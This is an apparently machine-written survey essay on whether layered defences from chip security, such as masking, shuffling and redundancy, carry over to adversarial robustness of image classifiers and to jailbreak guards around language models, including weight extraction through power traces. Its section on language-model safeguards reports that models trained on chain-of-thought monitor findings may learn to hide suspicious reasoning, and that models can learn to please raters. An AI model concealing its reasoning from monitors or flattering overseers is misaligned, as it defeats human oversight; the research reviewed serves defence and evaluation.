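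On handwritten digits, the system rejected or correctly classified between 94% and 99% of the adversarial examples. Its accuracy on ordinary digits was 98.6%, compared with 99.3% for the original network. Longer strings caught more attacks but slightly reduced accuracy. The attacks were designed to fool the original network, so the experiment did not show what would happen if someone searched for an image that produced another label's valid string.

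The key works by denying the attacker a gradient, but Zhao and colleagues argue that the defence is more than gradient masking, because training the network on a secret code changes which small perturbations fool it, rather than only hiding them. This is a good reason to expect that an attack prepared on another model will fail. However, small perturbations can still fool the retrained network, and an attacker may be able to find them by sending it queries.

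### Queries, and a test on larger images

*Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) raised this problem. Anyone who can see a keyed model's output can attack it without gradients, and therefore without the key. The paper again proposed a vote among models with different keys, which did better in its experiments than earlier keyed defences. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) still described earlier keyed models as robust against white-box attacks but not against black-box ones. A black-box attacker knows less, but the result makes sense if the white-box attacks needed gradients that could not be computed without the key, while the black-box attacks needed no gradients. The paper proposes a random ensemble of keyed models to deal with both kinds of attack, which raises the separate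 question of whether randomness at the time of use can protect a decision.

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, tested the idea on ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger and fall into 1,000 categories. They divided each image into square blocks and used the key to reorder the colour values within each block, which preserves the large-scale layout. They then took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and adapted it to the reordered ones. One version adjusted all of the network's roughly 87 million parameters, while another used LoRA, which trained only about 1.4 million.

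The attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. In one test, the attacker made adversarial examples on the original network. In another, which MaungMaung and colleagues call adaptive, the attacker repeated the defender's training with a guessed key and made the examples on the resulting network. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

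| Network | Ordinary images | Attack prepared on the original network | Attack prepared with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 85.1 | 0.0 | – |
| All parameters adjusted, 4-pixel blocks | 83.4 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| All parameters adjusted, 16-pixel blocks | 82.0 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| LoRA, 4-pixel blocks | 81.1 | 78.4 | 51.6 |
| LoRA, 16-pixel blocks | 79.7 | 79.0 | 0.7 |

The fully adjusted networks are the best evidence so far for keyed defences. They lost only two or three percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images, a great improvement on the 2019 results with photographs, and still classified almost 80% of attacked images correctly. The best network trained on adversarial examples classified about 60% correctly at the same attack strength, though MaungMaung and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because that network had no secret key.

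The last row shows that having more possible keys does not necessarily protect a network. A 16-pixel block has 768 values to reorder, while a 4-pixel block has 48, so the larger block allows far more keys. Yet an attacker who guessed the wrong key still reduced the accuracy of the network with 16-pixel blocks to below 1%. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA did not fully adapt the network to the reordering. If so, networks with different keys would have remained similar, and an attack on one would work on the others.

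In the successful rows, the attacker who knew about the defence did slightly worse than the one who ignored it. An attacker who knows more can always fall back on the simpler method, so this result suggests that the adaptive attack was not the strongest available. Both attackers also prepared their examples on a substitute network. Neither searched for mistakes by repeatedly querying the protected network, so the objection from 2020 remains unanswered.

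Giving every car or phone its own keyed model does have one advantage that chip designers would recognise. Someone who takes one device apart and finds a successful attack can't simply use it on all the others, just as extracting the key of one bank card does not reveal the key of the next. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still relies on a secret key, a fixed string of bits in its detector, and considers an attacker who knows the whole design except that string. The attacker treats the string as random and plans for many possible values at once, which tests the detector harder than guessing one key would. But the attacker still lacks the secret, as in 2018. It has remained true since then that a key can protect a fully retrained model against attacks prepared elsewhere.

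### Decoys and varied defences

The luring defence of Bernhard and colleagues, which puts an additional network in front of the protected one, also relies on something the attacker can't see. Suppose the protected network gives an image its highest score for "cat" and its second highest for "dog". To create the lure, they trained the additional network so that the combined network still ranks "cat" first but scores "dog" as far below it as possible. An attacker looking for the easiest way to change the combined network's answer should therefore find a different one from the easiest way to change the protected network's answer. When the defender runs the attacker's image through both, the protected network may still give the right label, or the two may disagree and reveal the attack.

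On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the strongest attack, the defence detected or correctly classified 39% of the adversarial examples, and the other 61% got through. The figure was only 19% when the additional network imitated the protected one without the special training, so the lure had a clear effect.

Bernhard and colleagues then combined this defence with adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answers anyway. The share rose from 39% to 88%, but this is weaker support for layering than it appears. The protected network gave the right label for 85% of the adversarial examples, so comparing the two outputs added only three percentage points. Most of the protection came from the adversarial training, the lure, or the two together, and the published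 figures do not separate them. The adversarially trained network classified only 41% of the examples correctly when an attacker had full access to it.

The combination also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, from 89% for the original network to 79% for the adversarially trained one. Comparing outputs also causes false alarms. In the version without adversarial training, exactly one of the two outputs was correct for about 10% of ordinary images, so at least that many would have looked like attacks. On a chip, two copies of the same computation agree whenever there is no fault, so a mismatch is much more informative.

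Bernhard and colleagues state that white-box access would defeat the scheme. An attacker with the combined model could extract the protected network from it and look for an image that fooled both. Adversarial training has lasted better, and developers now use it on language models too.

ATHENA, which Ying Meng and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses diversity more broadly. Each of its weak defences is a classifier trained on images altered in one way, such as by rotation or added noise, and the system combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. The hope is that a change that fools one classifier will not fool another that alters the image differently, although others have disputed that weak defences add up to a strong one. Keyed pixels, lures and varied classifiers mostly belong to an earlier period of research on image classifiers. Developers of language models have kept the general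 idea of combining defences that act at different points.

### Safeguards around a language model

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers can make AI systems more robust by layering several safeguards, an approach they call "defence-in-depth". The two main lines of defence they describe are making the model safer during development, and monitoring and controlling it once people are using it.

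During development, a company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model on human ratings of its answers, and use adversarial training to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Each method has known gaps. Filtering works better for removing a broad field of knowledge than a narrow kind of behaviour, and nobody can check an enormous data set perfectly. Human raters make mistakes, and models can learn to please them. Adversarial training needs examples of the failures it is meant to prevent, so developers keep updating their models as attackers find new failures.

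Once the model is in use, filters can screen requests and answers. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but add that they require extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Other safeguards monitor the model's internal activity or its written reasoning, require a person to approve important decisions, or restrict what an AI agent can do to the outside world. Watermarks and similar tools help people trace a model's output.

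The 2025 update compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. It puts training first, safeguards during use second, monitoring after release third, and society's ability to recover from harm last. These layers do different jobs, whereas masking and hiding both increase the number of traces an attacker needs, so a designer can multiply their effects. A watermark on a harmful answer may help an investigator but does not make the answer harder to obtain, so a designer can't simply multiply its effect in the same way.

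Layers can also interfere with one another. Developers sometimes monitor a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. Bengio and colleagues warn in the update that if developers also train the model on what the monitor finds, the model may learn to leave suspicious steps out of its reasoning while still giving harmful answers. The training safeguard then makes the monitoring less useful, much as redundancy can weaken masking on a chip.

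The update states with confidence that layering can offer much stronger protection than any single technique, but it reports that attackers can defeat several layers with an attack designed to break each of them. It concludes that the overall effectiveness of current measures remains uncertain, partly because developers and researchers have few shared ways to measure it.

### Which combinations help

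A study by Luo and Han, published in September 2026, tests combinations of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model give answers that its developer meant it to withhold. It covers 19 jailbreaks and 15 defences. The defences are of three kinds. Input guards block suspicious requests, input modifications change the request or add instructions to it, and output guards check the answer together with the request. Earlier studies had found that no single defence works best against every jailbreak, but Luo and Han believe theirs is the first to test combinations systematically.

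They first tried the 19 attacks on six models without additional defences and chose five effective attacks of different kinds. They gave each attack 100 harmful goals and a fixed number of attempts per goal, from 5 to 80 depending on the type of attack. They counted a goal as a success for the attacker if any attempt succeeded, which is stricter than averaging over attempts and closer to what a defender cares about. To measure usefulness, they had another language model compare the answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model.

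The best single defence was an input guard called WildGuard, which reduced successful attacks by 80% on average. Adding PromptGuard, a much smaller model that achieved 54% by itself, raised the reduction to 87%. The table lists the three combinations that Luo and Han recommend for different needs.

| Combination | Reduction in successful attacks | Change in usefulness | Size of the guards (parameters) | Added delay |
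|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
| Two input guards, an input modification and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds |

Four guards reduce usefulness less than two do because the larger combinations use a different second input guard, a model with 20 billion parameters that rejects fewer ordinary requests, and move WildGuard to the output. The choice of layers can therefore matter as much as their number. But the guards add considerable computation. Luo and Han measured the delay when protecting a model with 8 billion parameters, and the guards in the second combination were together more than four times that size.

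Without additional defences, the five attacks succeeded on between 91% and 100% of the goals for the two models in this part of the study. After a reduction of 94.6%, they still succeeded on about five goals in a hundred. That number would have been about three if the input and output guards had failed independently, which suggests that they missed some of the same attacks. Adding more guards of the same kind soon brought diminishing returns, as two output guards together stopped 84% of attacks and four stopped 88%. Input modifications alone reduced attack success by only 2% to 18%.

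Vicuna and GPT-3.5 were old by 2026, so Luo and Han repeated the test on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 harmful goals that were mostly new. The largest combination reduced successful attacks by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini, with almost no loss of usefulness. But it rejected about 8% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card. The pair of input guards rejected only about 1% of these requests but stopped fewer attacks. Without the guards, neither model rejected any.

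These results apply to attackers who write their own requests, see only the model's text and don't build up to a harmful request over a conversation. They do not cover harmful instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads. Luo and Han argue that attacks that work under these restrictions also work when the attacker has more freedom. Their test is therefore a sensible minimum, but a defence that passes it may still fail against an attacker with more options.

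They also chose the attacks for their success on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences. The study therefore shows how well layers stop people who use known jailbreaks, which is useful because copying a published prompt takes little skill. It does not test the layers against an adaptive attacker who knows which guards are in place. It also leaves out the strongest proprietary models, because the attacks so rarely got past their built-in safeguards in pilot runs that an additional layer would have had too few to stop.

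## The view that layering does not transfer

The attackers in Luo and Han's study used known jailbreaks without considering which guards were in place. People who doubt that layering transfers to models are thinking of an attacker who knows every layer and looks for a single input that gets past them all.

Three independent layers that each miss one harmful request in ten together let through only one in a thousand, provided that people write their requests without regard to the layers. An adaptive attacker instead looks for harmful requests that all three layers miss, and needs to find only one. A thousandth of all possible requests is still an enormous number, so the defender is safe only if no harmful request gets past all three layers or if nobody can find one that does. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this an asymmetry,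 because an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

On a chip with enough noise, each extra share multiplies the attacker's work, because the shares and the noise are new in every run and the attacker controls neither. The layers around a model, however, all check the same input, which the attacker chooses.

### Three combinations that failed in 2017

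He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They believed they were the first to study this systematically. They assumed a white-box, adaptive attacker. They drew 100 random test images each from the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, kept those that the network classified correctly, and measured how much an attacker had to change them to make the network misclassify them.

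Two of the three combinations had parts designed to work together. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) compared a network's output on an image with its outputs on simplified copies. Reducing the number of colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few pixels. If the outputs differ too much, the system rejects the image. Abbasi and Gagné combined a general classifier with specialists that each handle only some of the labels, hoping that no image would fool all of them. Classifying the ten digits this way takes 21 classifiers.

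He and colleagues assembled the third combination themselves from three detectors that different groups had proposed. It rejects an image if any detector flags it.

All three combinations failed. Against the first two, He and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried. For the third, they report the size of the change but no success rate. The table gives the average change as a Euclidean distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

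| Combination | Images | Change needed with no defence | With the strongest single layer | With all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Photographs | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| General classifier and specialists | Digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three separate detectors | Photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

Turning n pixels of a digit from black to white gives a distance of √n, so the undefended figure of 1.38 is equivalent to changing about two of the 784 pixels this way, and 4.76 to changing about 23. For the photographs, a distance of 0.18 spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by less than one step out of 255, which nobody would notice.

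Fooling feature squeezing as a whole took 23% more change to the digit images than fooling colour reduction alone. On photographs it took less. This is odd because an image that passes the combined check will normally fool the network on the colour-reduced copy too. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed some smaller changes. If so, the figures in the table are upper limits on the change an attacker needs. The altered photographs were also less suspicious than the originals by the detector's measure, with an average disagreement score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

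The specialists appear to have done better, raising the change needed to fool the system by 81%, but part of that increase may have nothing to do with the defence. He and colleagues attacked the specialists by aiming for a particular wrong label, chosen at random, while the figure for the undefended network seems to come from an easier test in which any wrong label counted. The three detectors raised the necessary change by about 60%, and images made to fool one detector often fooled another.

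Xu and colleagues disputed the result for feature squeezing. They repeated the attack on their own digit classifier, with a detection threshold about a hundred times stricter, and it succeeded on 68% of the images instead of all. They also objected that the attacker could change any pixel by any amount, which often produced digits that a person would find unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, the success rate fell to 1%, but they did not run this test on photographs.

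Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, then tried stronger settings of existing attacks on the same detector and reached success rates of nearly 100% on both kinds of image. On photographs, one attack fooled the system every time with changes of at most 0.07 per pixel and little visible distortion, but on digits it needed changes of up to 0.9, which clearly distorted the images. The objection by Xu and colleagues therefore holds fairly well for digits but not for photographs, which are closer to what most classifiers process in use.

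### Gradient masking in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Each was published with a claim, but no formal proof, that it withstood white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples without removing them. Six of these seven failed completely and one failed partly, under the conditions set in their own papers.

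The six classified at most 9% of the attacked images correctly, and the seventh classified 55%. The developers' claims for the two defences without gradient masking, adversarial training and a variant of it, proved accurate. Adversarial training classified 47% of the attacked photographs correctly, which is far from secure but about what its developers had said.

Some of the developers had also combined their defence with adversarial training. One such defence, thermometer encoding, converts each colour value in the input into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers reported that the combination classified 80% of attacked photographs correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone, so the added layer had made the model weaker. They explain that the combined model had been trained against a comparatively weak attack, which left it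 vulnerable to a stronger one.

Another defence, PixelDefend, cleans up an image before the network classifies it. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy on attacked images and thought that attacking the whole system would take too much computation to be practical. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced the accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more protection than the training alone.

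Athalye and colleagues don't count extra work for the attacker as protection. If finding an adversarial example takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, they consider the two equally robust. On a chip, a tenfold increase in the attacker's work would count as protection.

Both studies are old and concern the image classifiers of their time, but the pattern continued. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences whose developers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. The researchers had to fit the attack to each defence, and no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found gradient masking again in a newer ensemble defence and reported that two existing tests would have revealed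 it.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. Some defences have a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only the smallest of the changes a person would fail to notice. Language-model safeguards have fared much the same since 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against twelve defences, one at a time. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

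### What counts as a wrong output

A more theoretical argument against the transfer is that model developers, unlike chip designers, can't say exactly what they are protecting. A key is a definite string of bits, and an attack succeeds if it recovers that string, so no judgement is needed to decide whether it worked. Chip designers can define leakage just as exactly, as in Batina's definition of masking order.

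The corresponding statement for a classifier f is that f(x′) = y(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x, where y(x) is the right label. A computer can calculate f, but there is no formula for y. Developers know y only for images that people have labelled, and assume that the label stays the same within a small region around each image.

Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, point out that no single measure of distance captures what a person would see as the same image. A slight rotation hardly changes how a photograph looks to a person, but it can change many pixel values. Developers can't drop the limit ε on the attacker's changes either, because the attacker could then replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would be the right answer.

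Döttling and colleagues prove that not knowing the right measure can ruin a defence. In a simplified version of their example, each input consists of three encrypted copies of its label, each under a different and very long key, and the attacker can change one copy. A model with room for all three keys decrypts every copy and takes a majority vote, which a chip designer would call redundancy. A model with room for only one key is still safe if its developer knows in advance which copies the attacker can't change. Otherwise, the attacker changes the one copy the model can decrypt. The example shows that a model that is perfectly robust under one measure can be useless under another, though the task is artificial and provides little evidence about photographs.

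Earlier work used cryptography to construct tasks that no efficient classifier can perform robustly, even when the measure is fixed. Each input contains one copy of its label that is easy to read but that the attacker can change, and another that survives small changes but would take an impractical amount of computation to read. An efficient classifier has to rely on the first copy. Layering can't help with such a task, because a stack of efficient layers is itself an efficient classifier.

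Even deciding which inputs to accept is harder for a model than for a block cipher, which accepts any block of the right length. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, who had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users, found in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) that valid input is "ill-defined" for many systems. For example, a self-driving car should ignore a stop sign pictured on a poster, but the large labelled image sets that developers train on do not distinguish printed objects from real ones.

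*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models make the problem worse. An attack on an image classifier has a clear result, a wrong label, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Early tests searched the model's answer for certain phrases. Newer tests ask another language model to judge the answer, which Rando and colleagues consider circular. A defence whose output filter is similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while both miss the same harmful answers. Non-experts are not always reliable judges either, since they may not know whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. There is also no equivalent of ε, because the attacker may write any text.

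A designer of masked circuits can work out what a whole circuit guarantees from the guarantees of its parts, provided the parts meet certain conditions. This isn't possible for a developer who can't define exactly what a filter has to stop, because there are no such guarantees to combine. The developer can only test the layered filters on examples.

A missing definition can't be the whole explanation, though. The goal is clear for labelled test images and a fixed ε, yet Rando and colleagues describe this problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work. They also consider the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, since a language model could refuse to give certain answers in any context, while a classifier must still recognise real dogs without labelling a cat as a dog. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it remains difficult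 to define what the model must never write.

### How far the analogy with cryptography goes

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, wrote in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (*IEEE Computer*, May 2020) that research on machine learning security reminded him of research on code-breaking in the 1990s, when attacks came easily and new defences seldom lasted.

He used the comparison mainly to give practical advice. Attackers usually bypass good ciphers by exploiting the software around them, and he expected the same with machine learning. Researchers had made a plastic turtle that a classifier classified as a gun, but it would be far easier to hack into the system and swap the labels "turtle" and "gun".

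Schneier then warns that the analogy "only goes so far", because machine learning is nowhere near as mathematically sound as cryptography. He calls it a mess of "hack after hack, kludge after kludge". He was writing about ciphers rather than chip countermeasures, but the remark applies to layers too. Chip designers who add a share have a theory of how much harder this makes an attack and how much noise that requires, whereas developers who add a filter to a language model usually know only how well it did in tests.

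Cryptography's own mathematical footing is a matter of degree, since researchers have broken ciphers they once thought secure, as Schneier notes in the same essay.

Schneier expected machine learning security to settle down, as cryptography had, once people understood attack and defence better. That had not happened by May 2026, when *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* described a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

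### What the results leave open

He and colleagues broke three particular combinations, and most of the evidence from 2018 concerns single defences, so these results don't show that every added layer is worthless. The attackers in both studies knew everything about the network. Many real attackers see only a label or a written answer, although He and colleagues note that attackers can often manage without full access. Even with full access, the attackers usually had to change the images more when all the layers were in place. The increase was too small to stop them, but it might matter where an attacker has to make the change physically, for instance with stickers on a road sign.

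Evtimov and colleagues judge a defence by its "work factor", the effort an attacker must make. In their tests of deployed systems, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew the software and the models thoroughly. The researchers therefore suggest that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs. They also recommend several models that check one another, and separate guards around a model instead of retraining it, because developers can update guards quickly when a new attack appears.

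This seems to contradict Athalye and colleagues, who give no credit for slowing an attacker down. Whether delay helps depends largely on where the attacker does the work. Someone with a copy of the whole system can search for as long as necessary without being noticed, so a tenfold delay matters little. If every attempt has to go through the defender's service, the same delay gives the defender ten times as many chances to notice the attacker and close the account.

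Extra layers can also create new weaknesses. Evtimov and colleagues often found vulnerabilities in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not remove them. They expected their short-term measures, including models that check one another, to work only for a limited time.

Athalye and colleagues write that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest part, and their result for thermometer encoding shows that a combination can be weaker than that part. On this evidence, a developer with a limited budget would often do better to improve the best layer than to add another weak one.

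Rando and colleagues accept that complex stacks of safeguards have clearly helped protect users from harmful content. But they object that outsiders find it harder to test a system as it becomes more complex and its developers reveal less about it. Bronchain and Standaert had the same worry about chips whose designs are secret.

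## The view that hardware protects a model's secrets but not its decisions

A third view, between these two, is that whether hardware defences help depends on what the defender wants to protect. A neural network's weights are a secret stored in a device, much like a key, so masking, hiding and redundancy can protect them, and chip evaluators' methods can test that protection. But keeping the weights secret does not make the network's answers right, and an attacker who only wants a wrong answer may not need to attack the hardware.

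Several research groups have built protected neural-network hardware, so there is fairly good evidence on how well the cryptographic countermeasures work in it and how much overhead they add.

### Masking a network that reads digits

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) presents the first neural-network hardware with a countermeasure against power analysis. The network recognises handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Every weight is either +1 or −1, so multiplying by a weight either leaves a number unchanged or flips its sign. The paper assumes an attacker who measures the chip's power use and knows the inputs and the entire design except the weights. Without protection, the attack succeeded with only 200 power traces.

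To mask a pixel value a, the chip draws a random number r and splits a into two shares, r and a − r. A neuron mostly adds up weighted inputs, so the chip can do this for each share separately and add the two totals to get the right answer. Ciphers usually calculate within a fixed range, such as 0 to 255, that wraps round at the end, so 10 − 200 gives 66. A random r then makes a − r equally likely to take any value in the range, whatever a is. But a neural network needs the true result, −190, and the sign of a − r leaks information about a. If r is a random number from 0 to 255, a − r is negative about 2% of the time when a is 250 and about 98% of the time when a is 5.

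Dubey and colleagues therefore computed the sign bit in balanced logic and masked the rest. Two other steps were awkward to mask. Each neuron outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of its total, so the chip has to find the sign of the sum of two shares without adding them directly. It works through the shares one bit at a time and masks the carry at each step with a new random bit. At the output, the chip has to find the largest of ten scores, each also split into two shares. To compare a₁ + a₂ with b₁ + b₂, it compares a₁ − b₂ with b₁ − a₂, so it never combines the two shares of either score.

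The attack that had needed 200 traces failed against the masked chip even with 100,000. A second-order attack, which exploits the combined effect of both shares, succeeded with about 3,700. Masking therefore multiplied the number of traces a well-informed attacker needed by about 18, rather than by the 500 or more that the first attack's failure would suggest. This is expected with two shares and a low-noise test board. The balanced sign bit also leaked, after about 40,000 traces.

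### Masking every operation

*BoMaNet*, by the same three researchers, masks the sign bit too, by breaking each addition into steps on single bits. When the chip adds two bits a and b and a carry c from the previous column, the new bit is a ⊕ b ⊕ c and the new carry is ab ⊕ bc ⊕ ca. The chip can calculate the new bit on each share separately. The carry contains three multiplications, so every column needs three masked AND gates, each with fresh random bits. The designers also had to add registers between the steps to reduce glitches, so one 20-bit addition takes 100 clock cycles.

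A neuron in this network adds up hundreds of numbers, and each addition has to wait for the one before, which would have made the chip about a hundred times slower. The designers avoided this by having the chip work on 101 neurons in turn, starting an addition for the next neuron while earlier ones are still in progress. The running time rose by only 3.5%. But the chip has to store 101 unfinished totals, and the circuitry for this accounts for almost two-thirds of the added area. The masked chip is 5.9 times as large as the unprotected one. It showed no first-order leak of the weights in 2 million traces.

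Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, replaced the adder with one that takes 31 cycles, so the chip stores fewer unfinished totals. They report that this reduced the area-delay overhead, which combines circuit size and running time, from 5.4 to 4.7 times. Both figures compare only the number of lookup tables, which serve as logic gates on their test chip, but this matters little because the running time hardly changes.

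These networks were unusually easy to mask because their weights are single bits. Most networks multiply larger numbers, which is much harder to do on shares. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) cites a design in which three-share masking of the multiplying and adding circuits multiplied energy use by 37.9. Its designers reduced that factor to 5.5, with 64% more area, mainly by restricting weights to powers of two. Multiplying by such a weight shifts the bits of a number, as multiplying by 100 shifts decimal digits. The restriction hardly affected accuracy on two small tasks, recognising abnormal heart rhythms and epileptic seizures. Lee and colleagues warn that the overheads may not scale in the same way to larger networks that calculate with fractions.

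Other designers removed the sign problem by changing the network so that its arithmetic wraps round, as a cipher's does. However, *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers later broke such a design through a leak caused by heat.

### Shuffling and skipping

Neural networks suit shuffling because the neurons in a layer do not depend on one another, so the chip can compute them in any order. A block cipher has far fewer independent operations to reorder. Dubey and colleagues had their masked chip start each layer at a random neuron and continue in order from there. This added only 16 lookup tables. They estimate that, because there are 1,024 possible starting points, an attacker needs 1,024² (about a million) times as many traces. The factor would be about a thousand under the more cautious rule in Masure's lectures. In Dubey and colleagues'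 tests, shuffling kept the chip secure against a straightforward second-order attack for at least 3 million traces.

Such estimates hold only while the order stays secret. Puškáč and colleagues describe an earlier shuffling scheme for ordinary microcontrollers, whose designers calculated that an attacker would need about 47 million measurements even for a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons. Other researchers then found that the routine that produced the random order also leaked it, and the protection failed. Puškáč and colleagues fixed this by masking the leaking step. Compared with the original shuffling, the fix adds 4% to the running time of a layer with 100 neurons and 0.49% for one with 1,000, and it needs extra memory twice the size of the largest layer. On their small test network, the repaired version stopped an attack that recovered the weights of an unprotected version.

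Lower-overhead protection can fail completely. In January 2026, Casalino and colleagues broke MACPruning, the scheme that skips unimportant pixels. They attribute the failure to the principle of treating important and unimportant weights differently, and expect a more careful implementation to fail too.

### Detecting faults in a network

Redundancy also carries over when the aim is to detect physical tampering. Lee and colleagues describe attacks in which 10 to 20 well-chosen bit flips in the stored weights reduced a network to random guessing. A designer can guard against this with the error-detecting codes that protect ciphers. One scheme uses the least significant bit of each weight as a check bit, so it needs no extra storage and has almost no effect on accuracy. An attacker who can flip several bits may still get past it, so another group encrypts the weights and their check bits together.

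The same group put a small cipher next to the network to detect faults. The cipher repeatedly encrypts and decrypts a value, which should come back unchanged. A single wrong bit completely changes a cipher's output, whereas a network often tolerates random errors, so the cipher is the more sensitive detector. It detected all 3 million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic glitches in the group's tests, and added 5.9% to the chip's area. It can't detect a fault precise enough to hit the network and miss the cipher.

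### The same function, with the same mistakes

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a 2026 survey of these countermeasures, explains that a masked chip removes the masks after the computation to restore the correct outputs. "Correct" here means the output the unprotected network would have given, which may still be the wrong label.

Suppose a classifier calculates the score 3p − 2q from two pixel values, p and q, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A picture of a cat with p = 5 and q = 7 scores 1 and is correctly classified. An attacker who raises q to 8 changes the score to −1 and the answer to "dog". The table shows what a perfectly masked chip does with the altered picture in three runs.

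| Random shares of p and q | Their score | Remaining shares of p and q | Their score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 10 | 1 and 7 | −11 | −1 |
| 0 and 6 | −12 | 5 and 2 | 11 | −1 |
| 9 and 3 | 21 | −4 and 5 | −22 | −1 |

The values inside the chip differ from run to run, but the answer is always "dog". In general, let f(x) be the network's answer to an input x, and let g(x, r) be the masked chip's answer with random numbers r. The chip works properly only if g(x, r) = f(x) for every r. An adversarial example that fools f therefore fools g in every run, and adding more shares doesn't change this.

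The other countermeasures don't help either. Balanced logic changes only the power the chip draws, and shuffling the additions leaves the total the same. Two copies of the network give the same wrong label, and a check on the weights passes because nobody has altered them. MACPruning is a partial exception, since skipping pixels can occasionally change an answer, but it is designed to make that as rare as possible.

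The designers of masked networks do not claim that masking prevents wrong answers, but several point out that stolen weights would make adversarial examples easier to find.

### When the weights leak

An attacker without a model's weights can make adversarial examples on a different network, but these succeed less often or need larger changes. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) measured how much a side channel helps an attacker who can change each colour value by up to 5 steps out of 255. Adversarial examples made on a network reconstructed from power traces succeeded as often as those made on an exact copy of the model. Reaching that success rate took 5,000 traces if the leak depended on the number of bits that flipped, and 20,000 if it depended on the number of 1s in each value.

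The reconstructed networks were only approximate, but this matters less for weights than for keys, because a key with one wrong bit is useless, while a network with slightly wrong weights gives nearly the same answers and has nearly the same weaknesses. *DeepSteal* (2021) used only part of the information in the weights and still produced adversarial examples that lowered the target network's accuracy to between 1% and 2%, about as low as with full access. A countermeasure that protects the exact weights but lets an attacker estimate them therefore doesn't keep the model secret enough to prevent such attacks.

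An attacker may not even need the weights. Coqueret and Sentieys, with two colleagues, needed only the scores that the device did not output, and their method does not depend on the network's architecture. The masked output stage in MaskedNet and BoMaNet should make such an attack harder, because the chip finds the highest score without reassembling any of the scores.

How much a leak matters depends on what the developer assumed about the attacker's access. The classifiers with a secret key and the luring defence work only while the attacker can't see inside the system, so a side channel could break the assumption behind their published results. Masked hardware therefore contributes to the robustness of these defences. The results for adversarial training already assume an attacker with full access, so a leak does not make them worse.

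Hardware also can't keep secret what a model's answers reveal. Dubey and colleagues point out that a few million ordinary queries are enough to reconstruct networks like theirs closely, without any physical measurement. They conclude that the hardware needs to withstand only a few million traces, vastly fewer than designers aim for when protecting AES. On this argument, a designer could use a smaller masked gate that reduces the chip to roughly a third of its size. However, the smaller version began to leak after 270,000 traces. A detectable leak doesn't mean that the model has been stolen, but 270,000 is well short of a few million.

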